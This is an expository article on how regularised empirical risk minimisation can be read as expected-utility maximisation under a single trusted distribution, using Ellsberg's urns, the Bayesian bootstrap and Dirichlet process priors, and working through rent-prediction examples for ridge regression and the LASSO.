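# Regularised empirical risk minimisation as expected-utility maximisation under a single trusted distribution

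## Background: average loss, expected utility and unknown probabilities

Regularised empirical risk minimisation is the usual way to fit a machine-learning model. It searches for the parameters that minimise the average error on a sample of data plus a penalty on large parameter values. Expected-utility maximisation is the textbook account of rational choice under uncertainty. The decision-maker assigns a probability to each way the world might turn out and a utility to each outcome, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025), in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, treat the fitting method as a case of the decision rule. On their reading, a regularised learner resembles an expected-utility maximiser who settles on one probability distribution for the data and then acts as if it were certainly the true one.

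### Learning from a sample

Suppose someone wants to predict the rent of a flat from its floor area. Let x be the area and y the rent, both measured as differences from the city average (x in tens of square metres, y in hundreds of euros). The model is a straight line through the average flat whose slope θ is the only adjustable number, so it predicts a rent of θx. A data point ξ is a pair (x, y). The loss h(θ, ξ) measures how badly the model with slope θ predicts the data point ξ. A common choice is the squared error, h(θ, ξ) = (y − θx)².

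A forecaster cares less about the loss on any one flat than about the expected loss over the flats still to come. If the pairs follow a distribution p, this expected loss is the risk of θ:

R_p(θ) = E_p[h(θ, ξ)].

The same notation covers much larger models. Bariletto and colleagues give the example of sorting cases into two classes, where y is −1 or 1, θ holds all the weights of a neural network r_θ, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y · r_θ(x))). The loss is close to zero when the network's output is large in magnitude and has the same sign as y, and it grows when the sign is wrong.

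Ideally the forecaster would minimise the true risk, which is the risk under the distribution p★ that generates the data. Nobody can compute the true risk from a sample, because p★ covers every flat that could come on the market and the sample holds only a few. Infinitely many distributions could have produced those few, and they give different probabilities to the others. Where p★ is known, as with a fair die or a simulator, the forecaster can minimise the true risk by calculation instead of learning from a sample.

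What the forecaster does have is the empirical distribution p_n, which gives weight 1/n to each of the n observed points. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) puts p_n in the place of p★ and chooses the θ with the lowest average loss on the sample:

R_{p_n}(θ) = (1/n) Σ h(θ, ξ_i).

For three flats at (1, 3), (−1, −1) and (2, 4), the average loss is 2/3 + 2(θ − 2)², so ERM gives a slope of θ = 2 and an average loss of 2/3.

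A line fitted to only three flats can easily be too steep by chance, and the standard guard against this is a penalty on large coefficients. The learner minimises R_{p_n}(θ) + λθ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, the best slope falls from 2 to 1 and the average loss on the sample rises to 8/3. Whether the penalty improves the forecasts depends on p★. If rents really follow a line of slope t plus independent noise with mean zero and variance 1, and x² averages 2, the true risk is 1 + 2(θ − t)². When t is 1.2, the penalised slope has a true risk of 1.08 and the ERM slope 2.28. When t is 1.9, the penalised slope has the higher risk, 2.62 against 1.02. Data from three flats can't establish which value of t is right, so the forecaster has to choose λ partly on other grounds.

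### Utility with given and with inferred probabilities

Expected utility was first defined for gambles with stated probabilities. A lottery pays the outcome x_i with probability p_i, and its value is Σ p_i U(x_i), where U measures how much the person values each outcome. In their survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) trace the idea to Bernoulli in 1738 and its formal statement to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The curvature of U accounts for caution. If U is the square root of the money won, an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5 and a sure $50 has a utility of about 7.1, so the person takes the $50. In this setting, the person's choices reveal only the utilities,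 because the probabilities are given.

The probabilities in a horse race, unlike those of a roulette wheel, are not given. In 1926 Frank Ramsey described how one might infer a person's probabilities from her choices. If she is indifferent between a sure outcome with utility 30 and a bet with utility 100 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, her probability of rain must be 0.3. Ramsey's argument assumed expected utility. Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in 1954 and derived utilities and probabilities together from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Two people who both satisfy his axioms may still hold quite different probabilities for the same race.

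Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route in 1963 by keeping the wheel alongside the horses. In their framework an act gives a lottery with stated odds in each state: if horse A wins, say, a 30% chance of $100, and if horse B wins, an 80% chance. This makes it easy to mix acts. The mixture δf + (1 − δ)h gives, in every state, the lottery of f with probability δ and the lottery of h with probability 1 − δ. In their now usual form, the axioms are conditions on a person's preferences among acts:

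- **Order.** The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- **Monotonicity.** If f gives something at least as good as g in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
- **Independence.** If f is better than g, then mixing each of them with the same third act h, in the same proportion, leaves the mixture with f better than the mixture with g.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h beats g and another loses to it, so no act is infinitely good or bad.
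- **Non-degeneracy.** The person prefers at least one act to another.

Bariletto and colleagues count continuity and non-degeneracy as technical conditions and the other three as claims of substance. Anyone who meets all five ranks acts by the number

V(f) = ∫_S u(f(s)) Q(ds),

which for finitely many states is just the sum of Q(s) · u(f(s)). Here S is the set of states, u is a utility function and Q is a probability distribution over the states. The preferences pin Q down uniquely, although nobody told the person any probabilities for the states and she may never have thought of one. The theorem says only that she chooses as though she had Q in mind.

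Most of the later argument depends on the independence axiom. Machina and Siniscalchi use a coin toss to explain the version for lotteries. Suppose that on tails you receive h whatever you choose, and on heads you receive either f or g, depending on your choice. Your choice makes a difference only on heads, so you should choose as you would between f and g alone. Savage's counterpart, the sure-thing principle, replaces the coin with an event of unknown probability. If two acts give the same outcomes whenever the event does not occur, those outcomes should not affect the choice between the acts.

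Stated that way, independence is hard to reject. It also implies, less obviously, that a person who is indifferent between f and g must be indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Mixing them therefore can't make her better off, even when f does well in exactly the states where g does badly.

### Known odds, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urns

Economists often use "risk" to mean uncertainty with known probabilities, whereas statisticians use it to mean expected loss. Here "risk" always means expected loss, and "known odds" refers to the economists' notion. "Ambiguity" means uncertainty about which probability distribution is correct.

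The standard illustration comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and you have checked this. You win $100 if the ball you draw has the colour you bet on, and nothing otherwise. Ellsberg asked people whether they would rather bet on red or on black within each urn, and they typically had no preference. He then asked which urn they would rather draw from when betting on red, and which when betting on black. A majority preferred Urn II both times, a small minority preferred Urn I both times, and some remained indifferent.

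To explain the majority's choices by expected utility, we would need a probability q of drawing red from Urn I that is consistent with them. If $100 has utility 1 and $0 has utility 0, the expected utility of a bet equals its probability of winning.

| q | Red from Urn I | Black from Urn I | Either colour from Urn II | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Urn II for red, Urn I for black |
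| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No preference |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Urn I for red, Urn II for black |

No row gives Urn II for both colours, and no other value of q would, because preferring Urn II for red requires q < 0.5 and preferring it for black requires 1 − q < 0.5, which means q > 0.5. Changing the shape of the utility function does not remove the contradiction, because every bet has the same two prizes and anyone who likes money ranks the bets by their probability of winning. The preferences of the minority who favour Urn I for both colours lead to the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed.

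If a person holds probabilities over the possible contents of the urn, these still average out to a single q for one draw. The probability of red is 0.5 if every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and also if each ball is independently as likely to be red as black. Machina and Siniscalchi credit Keynes with the observation that these two beliefs agree about one draw but differ about several. For two draws, returning the ball in between, the probability of two reds is about 0.335 under the first belief and about 0.253 under the second. The spread of a person's beliefs about the urn therefore affects the expected utility of some bets, but not of Ellsberg's, which each depend on a single draw.

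An example shows the trouble with the independence axiom. Suppose someone is indifferent between f, the bet on red from Urn I, and g, the bet on black from the same urn. After the draw, a fair coin toss decides which of the two bets counts. This mixture wins with probability 0.5 whichever colour was drawn, exactly like a bet on Urn II. Independence requires this person to find the mixture no better than f, and therefore a bet on Urn II no better than a bet on Urn I. Most people evidently do find the mixture better, because they value it as a hedge against not knowing what is in Urn I.

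Ellsberg collected his answers informally, "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but the pattern has held up well in the laboratory. Machina and Siniscalchi review experiments with students from 1961 onwards, and others with business owners, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives, which found the same general preference for known odds. However, several experimenters found a much weaker preference when subjects priced each bet separately instead of comparing bets side by side. Ellsberg himself suspected that many people would prefer an unknown chance to a known 10% chance of winning, since the unknown one might be much higher. Yoram Halevy's 2007 experiment bears on the reply about beliefs one level up. He included two-stage gambles in which all the odds were known. Subjects who valued these the same as the equivalent one-stage gamble, as someone who averages over the stages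 would, typically showed no preference between Ellsberg's urns.

Such a person is ambiguity-neutral. She judges each choice by its expected result averaged over the candidate distributions, and ignores how much that result varies between them. An ambiguity-averse person, offered two choices with the same average, prefers the one whose expected result varies less. If every composition of Urn I is equally likely, a bet on it has a chance of winning anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, while a bet on Urn II has a chance of exactly 0.5. The neutral person is indifferent between the two bets, and the averse person prefers Urn II. Both attitudes are separate from caution about known odds, so someone with the square-root utility above, who prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100, may still be indifferent between the urns.

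Anyone who satisfies the Anscombe-Aumann axioms is ambiguity-neutral, because V(f) is an average under Q and contains no term for doubt about Q itself. Bariletto and colleagues describe such a decision-maker as strongly confident despite facing ambiguity. She forms one precise probability assessment and calculates with it as she would with the known odds of a wheel.

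## How minimising average loss becomes expected utility

A forecaster who fits a line to rents doesn't mention acts or states of the world, so we have to decide what counts as each before we can read her as an expected-utility maximiser.

### A dictionary between the two theories

Bariletto and colleagues start from the obvious translation, in which the state is the data point. An investor, for example, chooses a portfolio θ, the market delivers an outcome ξ, and she maximises the expected value of her utility u(θ, ξ) under a distribution p. If u is −h, where h is the loss, she is minimising risk. This translation takes p as given, so it cannot represent doubt about p. Their main translation therefore treats the data distribution itself as the uncertain state.

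| Decision theory | Learning from data |
|---|---|
| State s | Candidate distribution p |
| Act f | Parameter θ, which has a risk R_p(θ) under each p |
| Utility u(f(s)) | Negative risk, −R_p(θ) |
| Belief Q over states | Belief Q over candidate distributions |
| Maximise the Q-average of u(f(s)) | Minimise the Q-average of R_p(θ) |

Suppose the forecaster thinks that rents follow a line of slope 1.2 or 1.9, with the same noise and floor areas as before, so that a fitted slope θ has a risk of 1 + 2(θ − t)² when the true slope is t. A fitted slope of 1.5 has a risk of 1.18 in the first state and 1.32 in the second. If she gives the two states equal probability, its average risk is 1.25 and its expected utility is −1.25. The average risk of a slope θ is 1.245 + 2(θ − 1.55)², so she chooses 1.55.

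Anscombe and Aumann's horse race and roulette wheel fit this setting quite well. The race determines which p is true, and the wheel then draws ξ from p at known odds. Bariletto and colleagues leave out the wheel and treat the risk as the consequence, which gives the same ranking with less notation.

The translation is looser than the theorem because Anscombe and Aumann derive Q from a person's preferences, whereas in machine learning someone has to supply Q, usually as a function of the sample. It is also unclear whether a distribution can serve as a state, since nobody observes p and a bet on it seems impossible to settle. *Classical subjective expected utility* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2013) addresses a closely related problem by placing the statistician Abraham Wald's assumption that the data come from some process in a known class inside Savage's framework. *Model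 and Predictive Uncertainty* builds on this formulation and requires the candidate distributions to be identifiable, meaning that some rule applied to observable events picks out the true one with probability 1. For independent draws, the long-run frequencies in an infinite sequence would do this. A belief over distributions then amounts to odds for betting on which one is true, although such a bet may pay out only in the limit.

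### Why only the average distribution matters

Suppose there are finitely many candidates p_1, …, p_m and the forecaster gives p_j the probability Q_j. Writing out the average risk and changing the order of summation gives

Σ_j Q_j R_{p_j}(θ) = Σ_j Q_j Σ_ξ p_j(ξ) h(θ, ξ) = Σ_ξ [Σ_j Q_j p_j(ξ)] h(θ, ξ).

The expression in square brackets is the probability of ξ averaged over the candidates. These averages make up the predictive distribution, p_Q, so

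E_{p∼Q}[R_p(θ)] = R_{p_Q}(θ).

Averaging the risk over the forecaster's many distributions gives the risk under a single distribution, their average. This works because expected loss is linear in p, so an equal mixture of two distributions has a risk halfway between theirs. The loss need not be linear in θ, so the argument applies to neural networks as well as linear models. With continuous data the sums become integrals, and changing their order is valid if, for instance, the loss is never negative.

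In the rent example, the predictive distribution gives a flat of size x an average rent of 1.55x. The variance is 1 + 0.1225x², because the true slope lies 0.35 above or below 1.55. The risk under this distribution is again 1.245 + 2(θ − 1.55)². Uncertainty about the slope is now treated as extra noise, which adds 0.245 to the risk for every θ and so does not affect which θ is best.

Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the result for the case where Q is a Bayesian posterior. They put the prior on the data distribution, whereas a textbook Bayesian would put it on θ and report, for example, the posterior mean or mode. The forecaster then chooses θ to minimise expected loss under the posterior predictive distribution, so θ need not describe how the data arise. Bariletto and Ho see a problem in treating this distribution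 like known odds, because Q is partly subjective and a statistician may be averse to relying on it.

To see how much the collapse throws away, take a simpler forecast. A landlord wants to know whether a flat will stand empty for a month. Let ξ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, let the forecast θ be a number from 0 to 1, and let the loss be the absolute error |ξ − θ|. If flats stand empty with probability p, the risk is

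R_p(θ) = p(1 − θ) + (1 − p)θ.

One landlord is certain that p = 0.48. Another has heard that the local employer will either expand or close, and thinks p is 0.08 or 0.88 with equal probability, so her average is also 0.48.

| Forecast θ | Risk if p = 0.08 | Risk if p = 0.48 | Risk if p = 0.88 | Average risk, either landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
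| 1 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Both landlords choose θ = 0. For the one who is unsure about the employer, this forecast is either very good or very bad. A forecast of 0.5 would remove all of that variation but raise average risk by 0.02. If she is ambiguity-neutral, she keeps θ = 0, and would do so however small the increase.

The spread still affects how the unsure landlord responds to new data. Suppose one flat comes on the market and stands empty. The certain landlord keeps p at 0.48 and still forecasts 0. The unsure landlord uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the bad scenario from 0.5 to about 0.92. Her predictive probability rises from 0.48 to about 0.81, so she switches to a forecast of 1.

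Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, describe the opposite case, in which the spread shrinks while the mean stays the same. Their decision-maker starts with every value of p equally likely and sees equal numbers of ones and zeros after four observations and again after ten. Her predictive probability of a one is one half at the start and at both later points, while the standard deviation of her belief about p falls from 0.29 to 0.19 and then 0.14. If she is ambiguity-neutral, she will make the same choice all three times when its outcome depends only on the next observation. Seeing a one next would raise her predictive probability to 0.67 at the start, but only to 0.54 after ten observations.

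This is consistent with the theorem that a person's preferences determine Q uniquely, because the theorem relies on her preferences among all possible acts. The forecaster ranks only acts whose utility is linear in p, and those preferences can determine at most the mean of Q. As with two draws from Ellsberg's urn, a bet that two flats will both stand empty would distinguish the landlords, because its chance of winning is about 0.23 for the certain landlord and 0.39 for the unsure one.

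### Two forecasters who both choose the ERM slope

Bariletto and colleagues interpret ERM as the choice of a Q that puts all its weight on the empirical distribution p_n. In the earlier example with three flats, a forecaster with this belief is certain that the next flat's (x, y) will be (1, 3), (−1, −1) or (2, 4), and that each has probability 1/3. She perceives no ambiguity and chooses the slope of 2. Hardly anyone who fits models by ERM would say they believe this.

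Every Q with mean p_n leads to the same criterion, so the forecaster need not be certain that p_n is the true distribution. *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (Rubin, 1981) gives a well-known example of such a Q. Two years earlier, Bradley Efron had introduced the bootstrap, which draws n points from the sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times to see how much the estimate varies. In each resample, a data point has a weight of 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. Rubin kept the data fixed and treated the weights as unknown quantities with a posterior distribution.

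*Bayesian Bootstrap Inference for the ROC Surface* (2018) explains how Rubin arrived at that posterior. If the n observed values are all different, the probability of seeing each of them once is proportional to the product of their weights, w_1w_2⋯w_n. Rubin's prior is proportional to 1/(w_1w_2⋯w_n), so the two cancel and every set of non-negative weights that add up to 1 is equally likely under the posterior. This is the Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution. For three flats, you can draw the weights by breaking a stick of length 1 at two random points and using the lengths of the pieces.

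Rubin's prior has an infinite total, so it isn't a probability distribution and can't be anyone's opinion before seeing data. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) describes the Bayesian bootstrap as the non-informative limit of the posterior from a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over whole distributions. In *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, Hjort (2026) takes the connection as support for Efron's method too. He concludes that the common misreading of a bootstrap histogram as a posterior distribution for the parameter "isn't so incorrect after ...".

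Each weight has a mean of 1/n, so the predictive distribution is p_n and the average risk is the average loss on the sample. A forecaster who holds the Bayesian bootstrap posterior therefore also chooses a slope of 2, but she is quite uncertain about the risk at that slope. The losses on the three flats are 1, 1 and 0, so the risk is w_1 + w_2, which could be anything from 0 to 1 and has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.24. In general, the standard deviation of the risk is that of the observed losses divided by √(n + 1), so it shrinks as the sample grows. She perceives this ambiguity but ignores it when she chooses, so nobody could tell from the slope she fits whether she perceives ambiguity or, like the certain forecaster, perceives none.

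The doubtful forecaster could put her uncertainty to other uses. Lyddon, Walker and Holmes (2018), in *Nonparametric learning from Bayesian models with randomized objective functions*, draw a distribution from the posterior, find the parameter that is best for that distribution, and repeat. Their prior is centred on a parametric model, with a number c for how far to trust it, and c = 0 gives the Bayesian bootstrap. *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap* (2017) applies the same procedure to parameters that minimise an expected loss of any kind. For the three flats, the best slope given the weights is

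(3w_1 + w_2 + 8w_3) / (w_1 + w_2 + 4w_3),

which lies between 1 and 3 and has a standard deviation of about 0.29. This is useful information about how well the data determine the slope, but it doesn't settle which slope to use. Averaging the best parameters is also a different operation from minimising the average loss. The answers happen to agree here, at 2. They disagree for the landlord who is unsure about the employer. Her best forecasts in the two scenarios are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and yet 0 has the lowest average loss.

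The doubtful forecaster doesn't know how common each of the three flats is, but she is certain that there is no fourth kind. *Beyond objective priors for the Bayesian bootstrap analysis of survey data* quotes Rubin's remark that both bootstraps assume every possible distinct value has already appeared in the sample. Rubin called the model assumptions "somewhat peculiar" and warned against using either method without asking whether they were reasonable. Choosing a different Q with mean p_n can't remove her certainty. Since probabilities can't be negative, a set of unseen flats with an average probability of zero must have probability zero under almost every candidate.

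With some losses, a person can minimise average loss without believing anything as strange as p_n. With squared error, the risk depends on p only through the averages of x², xy and y². Any distribution that matches the sample on those three numbers (2, 4 and 26/3) gives exactly the same criterion as p_n, including smooth distributions that allow for every size of flat. Someone who fits a line by least squares must still trust the three sample averages as if they were exact, and a more complicated loss would commit her to more features of the sample.

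### What fails when the evaluation is not an expected loss

The collapse depends on judging each candidate distribution by its expected loss, but some people use other measures. Banking rules, for example, use expected shortfall, which at level α is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of cases. A learner that minimises the average of the worst tenth of its losses is minimising expected shortfall at level 0.9.

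Van Oosten and Wang ask what ambiguity neutrality should mean for someone who uses such a measure. They separate three ingredients. A statistic γ turns a distribution of losses into one number, and it describes how the person evaluates a choice when the odds are known. Q describes the ambiguity she perceives. A further parameter λ describes her attitude to it, with λ_0 for neutrality. If ρ is her overall evaluation of a choice X, they define predictive ambiguity neutrality as

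ρ(X; Q, λ_0) = γ(X | p_Q).

A neutral person forms the predictive distribution and then applies her usual statistic to it, as she would to known odds. For expected loss, averaging the distributions first gives the same answer as evaluating each one and averaging the results.

Their theorem shows that this freedom is special to expected loss. It covers averages of the form ℓ⁻¹(E_Q[ℓ(γ)]), where ℓ is a continuous, strictly increasing function (the ordinary average is the case ℓ(t) = t). It also allows rules other than the mean for reducing Q to one distribution, provided the rule keeps any probability on which all the candidates agree. If the average of γ over the candidates equals γ under the reduced distribution, for every Q and every choice with bounded losses, then γ must be the expected loss on the scale set by ℓ, and the rule must be the mean. The theorem assumes uncountably many states,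 as is usual with continuous data.

The key step in the proof considers an extreme belief in which every candidate distribution puts all its weight on one state, so the only uncertainty is which candidate is true. Given the candidate, the loss is a fixed number, and every allowed statistic returns that number. Averaging over Q then gives an expected loss, whatever γ is. This can match γ under a single distribution only if γ is itself an expected loss.

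To see what goes wrong, suppose the landlord who is unsure about the employer judges forecasts by their expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst half of cases. A forecast of 0 has a loss of 1 with probability p and no loss otherwise, so its expected shortfall is 2p, up to a maximum of 1. A forecast of 1 has an expected shortfall of 2(1 − p), with the same maximum.

| Forecast θ | Shortfall if p = 0.08 | Shortfall if p = 0.88 | Average of the two | Shortfall under the predictive, p = 0.48 |
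|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 1 |

No single distribution she could trust would produce both averages. An expected shortfall of 0.58 for the forecast of 0 would require p = 0.29, while 0.62 for the forecast of 1 would require p = 0.69. So a person who averages expected shortfalls doesn't act as if she knew the odds, and a learner that does the same can't be interpreted as someone with one trusted distribution.

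The averages are also too low. Under the predictive distribution, 48% of cases have a loss of 1 when the forecast is 0, and these nearly fill the worst half. When she evaluates the scenarios separately, the worst half of the good scenario consists mostly of cases with no loss, which pull the average down. Van Oosten and Wang prove that spreading Q out around the same mean can lower the average expected shortfall but never raise it. They point out that if a bank could set its capital requirement this way, it would gain by professing more doubt about its models, whereas a regulator would want doubt to make the bank more careful.

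The two forecasters behind ERM no longer agree either. At a slope of 2, the expected shortfall over the worst half is 1 for the forecaster who is certain of p_n and about 0.92 for the one who averages it over the Bayesian bootstrap weights. Someone who wants to use expected shortfall and stay neutral can avoid the problem by working out the predictive distribution before applying it, and Van Oosten and Wang's theorem doesn't count against doing so.

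### Dislike of large losses and dislike of ambiguity

An ambiguity-neutral forecaster can still be cautious through her choice of loss function. Under absolute error, both landlords forecast 0 and accept a 48% chance of the largest possible loss. Squared error penalises an error of 1 four times as heavily as an error of 0.5, and the best forecast becomes the mean of p, 0.48. The largest possible loss falls from 1 to about 0.27. But the landlord who is certain of p and the one who is unsure again make the same forecast. For the unsure landlord, the risk of forecasting 0.48 is about 0.234 in one scenario and 0.266 in the other, with an average of 0.2496. A forecast of 0.5 has a risk of 0.25 in both. It would eliminate the variation and raise the average risk by 0.0004, but under this criterion she still chooses 0.48.

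To respond to the variation she would need a curve in a different place. Let ℓ and φ be increasing functions that curve upwards, and compare

E_{p∼Q}[E_{ξ∼p}[ℓ(h(θ, ξ))]] and E_{p∼Q}[φ(E_{ξ∼p}[h(θ, ξ)])].

Curvature in ℓ applies to the loss on each data point. The inner expectation is still linear in p, so averaging over Q gives the expected loss under the mean of Q, and the spread of Q has no effect. Curvature in φ applies to the risk under each candidate distribution, so a very bad candidate counts for more than an equally good one. Bariletto and colleagues compare φ to the curve of a utility function, which produces caution about known odds in the same way.

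The two kinds of caution can lead to the same forecast. If the landlords raise the error to the fourth power instead of squaring it, their best forecast moves from 0.48 to about 0.49. A dislike of ambiguity would also pull the unsure landlord towards 0.5, so someone who saw only her forecast couldn't tell which kind of caution produced it. To find out, one could change the spread of her beliefs while keeping their mean at 0.48, and see whether the forecast moves.

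## How a penalty becomes imaginary data

The two forecasters who minimise plain average loss are both certain that every future flat will match one in the sample. A forecaster who drops that assumption has to give some probability to flats she hasn't seen, which adds a second term to her criterion. For one choice of belief, this term is the penalty λθ² from the rent example. Least squares with such a penalty is called ridge regression.

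### A prior over whole distributions

In 1973 Thomas Ferguson proposed the Dirichlet process (DP), a prior for someone who doesn't want to commit to a shape for the data distribution. The user chooses a centre p_0, which is her best guess at the distribution before she sees any data, and a concentration α > 0, which controls how closely she expects the true distribution to resemble p_0. To define the process, divide the possible data points into any finite number of sets A_1, …, A_k. The probabilities that the unknown p gives to these sets then follow

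(p(A_1), …, p(A_k)) ∼ Dirichlet(αp_0(A_1), …, αp_0(A_k)).

A Dirichlet distribution with parameters a_1, …, a_k has a density proportional to the product of the terms w_j^(a_j − 1), where the weights w_j are non-negative and add up to 1. The Bayesian bootstrap posterior sets every a_j to 1. If p is drawn from a Dirichlet process with base distribution p_0 and concentration α, then for any event A, p(A) has mean p_0(A) and variance p_0(A)(1 − p_0(A))/(1 + α). Suppose p_0 gives probability one half to rents above the city average. If α = 2, every share of flats with above-average rents from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the standard deviation is 0.29. If α = 99, the standard deviation is 0.05.

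Updating is easy. If n_j of the n observations fall in A_j, the probability of the data is proportional to the product of the terms w_j^(n_j). Multiplying this by the prior density adds n_j to each exponent, so the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αp_0(A_j) + n_j. The same holds however finely we divide up the data points. The posterior is therefore another Dirichlet process, with concentration α + n and centre

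p_Q = n/(α + n) · p_n + α/(α + n) · p_0.

Since the mean of a Dirichlet process is its centre, p_Q is also the predictive distribution. The prior has the same weight as α imaginary observations distributed according to p_0. With four different flats in the sample and α = 2, the next flat is a repeat of any given one of the four with probability 1/6 and a new draw from p_0 with probability 1/3. If all four rent above the average, and p_0 gives probability 1/2 to an above-average rent, the next one also rents above the average with probability 4/6 + 2/6 · 1/2 = 5/6. As α approaches zero, the weight of the imaginary flats does too, and p_Q approaches p_n.

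*Bayesian analysis for a generalised Dirichlet process prior* (2026) derives a mixture of the same form for a wider family of priors, provided that p_0 gives no single point positive probability and no two observations coincide.

An ambiguity-neutral forecaster needs only the predictive distribution, and because risk is linear in p, her criterion splits into two parts:

R_{p_Q}(θ) = n/(α + n) · R_{p_n}(θ) + α/(α + n) · R_{p_0}(θ).

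Multiplying by (α + n)/n does not change which θ is best, so she may as well minimise

R_{p_n}(θ) + (α/n) · R_{p_0}(θ).

In regularised ERM, the penalty is the expected loss on the imaginary data, and its weight shrinks as the real sample grows. Keeping the penalty strength λ = α/n fixed as n grows means adding imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones, which no fixed prior would justify. In their experiments, Bariletto and colleagues choose the concentration α by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data. When α is chosen this way, it is more a tuning parameter than a degree of belief.

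### The ridge case

Let p_0 be a standard normal distribution, so that y and the inputs x_1, …, x_d are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Write θ·x for the linear forecast and ‖θ‖² for the squared length of θ, which is the sum of the squared coefficients. The expected squared loss is

E[(y − θ·x)²] = E[y²] − 2 Σ_j θ_j E[x_j y] + Σ_j Σ_k θ_j θ_k E[x_j x_k] = 1 + ‖θ‖².

The middle term is zero because y is independent of the inputs, and only the terms with j = k remain in the last one. The criterion is therefore the average loss plus (α/n)‖θ‖², up to a constant, as Bariletto and Ho prove.

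Anyone who believes this p_0 thinks the inputs carry no information about y. Without data, she would set θ to zero and forecast the average rent for every flat. Any other slope would make her forecasts vary with area and add ‖θ‖² to her expected loss.

Suppose she sees four flats with x = 1, 1, 2, 2 and y = 1, 3, 3, 5, and again fits a line through the average flat, without an intercept. The sum of x² is 10 and the sum of xy is 20, so least squares gives a slope of 20/10 = 2. With α = 2 the best slope is 20/(10 + 2), or about 1.67.

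| Slope θ | Average loss on the four flats | Penalty θ²/2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 1.67 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

She could get the same slope by adding two flats to the sample, one with x = 1 and one with x = −1, both at the average rent. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, instead add one row of data per coefficient, which here would be a single flat with x = √2 and y = 0. They trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1950 that every prior should make sense as the result of a hypothetical past experiment. Treating a penalty as imaginary data makes its strength easier to judge. In the earlier example with three flats, λ = 2 corresponds to α = 6, or twice as many imaginary flats as real ones.

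But the count depends on how much the imaginary flats vary in area. If their areas have variance v instead of 1, the penalty is (αv/n)θ², so two imaginary flats with v = 1 have the same effect as 200 with v = 0.01. The fitted slope depends on α and v only through their product. A change of units can also easily change p_0 by accident. If the forecaster measured area in square metres instead of tens of square metres and kept a standard normal p_0, the imaginary flats would all be very close to the average size, and her slope would be 1.996 in the old units.

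p_0 can also describe inputs that help predict the output. If the imaginary flats follow a line of slope 1.5, with v = 1, the penalty becomes (α/n)(θ − 1.5)² and the best slope is (20 + 3)/12, or about 1.92. Bariletto and Ho suggest using p_0 to express what a researcher already suspects about the data, such as correlations between inputs.

They also argue that the new criterion varies less from sample to sample than the average loss, because R_{p_0} isn't random, but introduces a bias that vanishes as n grows. Part of this reduction is only a matter of scale, since multiplying the criterion by (α + n)/n makes it vary exactly as much as the average loss without changing the minimiser. The reduction in the slope's variance is more relevant. If the areas are fixed and the noise in rents has variance 1, the slope's variance falls from 1/10 under least squares to 10/144, or about 0.07.

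### Why the LASSO doesn't fit

The LASSO, an alternative to ridge, penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, Σ|θ_j|, and tends to set some coefficients exactly to zero. Bariletto and Ho claim the same equivalence for it in the second half of their proposition. They take p_0 to be normal with mean zero and give input j a variance of 1/|θ_j|. The expansion above then gives a constant plus Σ θ_j²/|θ_j|, and this sum simplifies to Σ|θ_j|.

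The algebra is right, but this p_0 depends on the θ under evaluation. The forecaster judges a slope of 2 on imaginary flats whose areas have variance 0.5, and a slope of 0.5 on imaginary flats whose areas have variance 2. For a slope of zero the variance would be infinite, so there is no such distribution. An expected-utility maximiser uses the same Q for every act, so a forecaster whose beliefs about the city's flats change with the line she is considering is not maximising expected utility.

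For the four flats with α = 2, the LASSO criterion is the average loss plus |θ|/2, and the best slope is 1.9. Under the belief attached to that slope, areas have a variance of 1/1.9, or about 0.53. If she kept this belief and minimised her expected loss, she would choose a slope of 1.81 instead.

A cleverer choice of p_0 can't repair the argument. Under any fixed p_0 with finite variances, the expected squared loss has the form a − 2b·θ + θ·Mθ, where a, b and M collect the averages of y², x_j y and x_j x_k. This is quadratic in θ. With one coefficient,

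R(θ) + R(−θ) − 2R(0) = 2Mθ²,

which quadruples when θ doubles. For a penalty of c|θ| the same combination is 2c|θ|, which only doubles, so the two can agree only if c = 0. Replacing the Dirichlet process with another prior doesn't help either, because every average of quadratic risks is quadratic. With squared error as the loss, then, the LASSO criterion is not the expected loss of any forecaster with a fixed belief. When Bariletto and colleagues restated the proposition in 2025, they included only ridge. The LASSO is easier to understand as a worst-case criterion.

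### Weight decay and other losses

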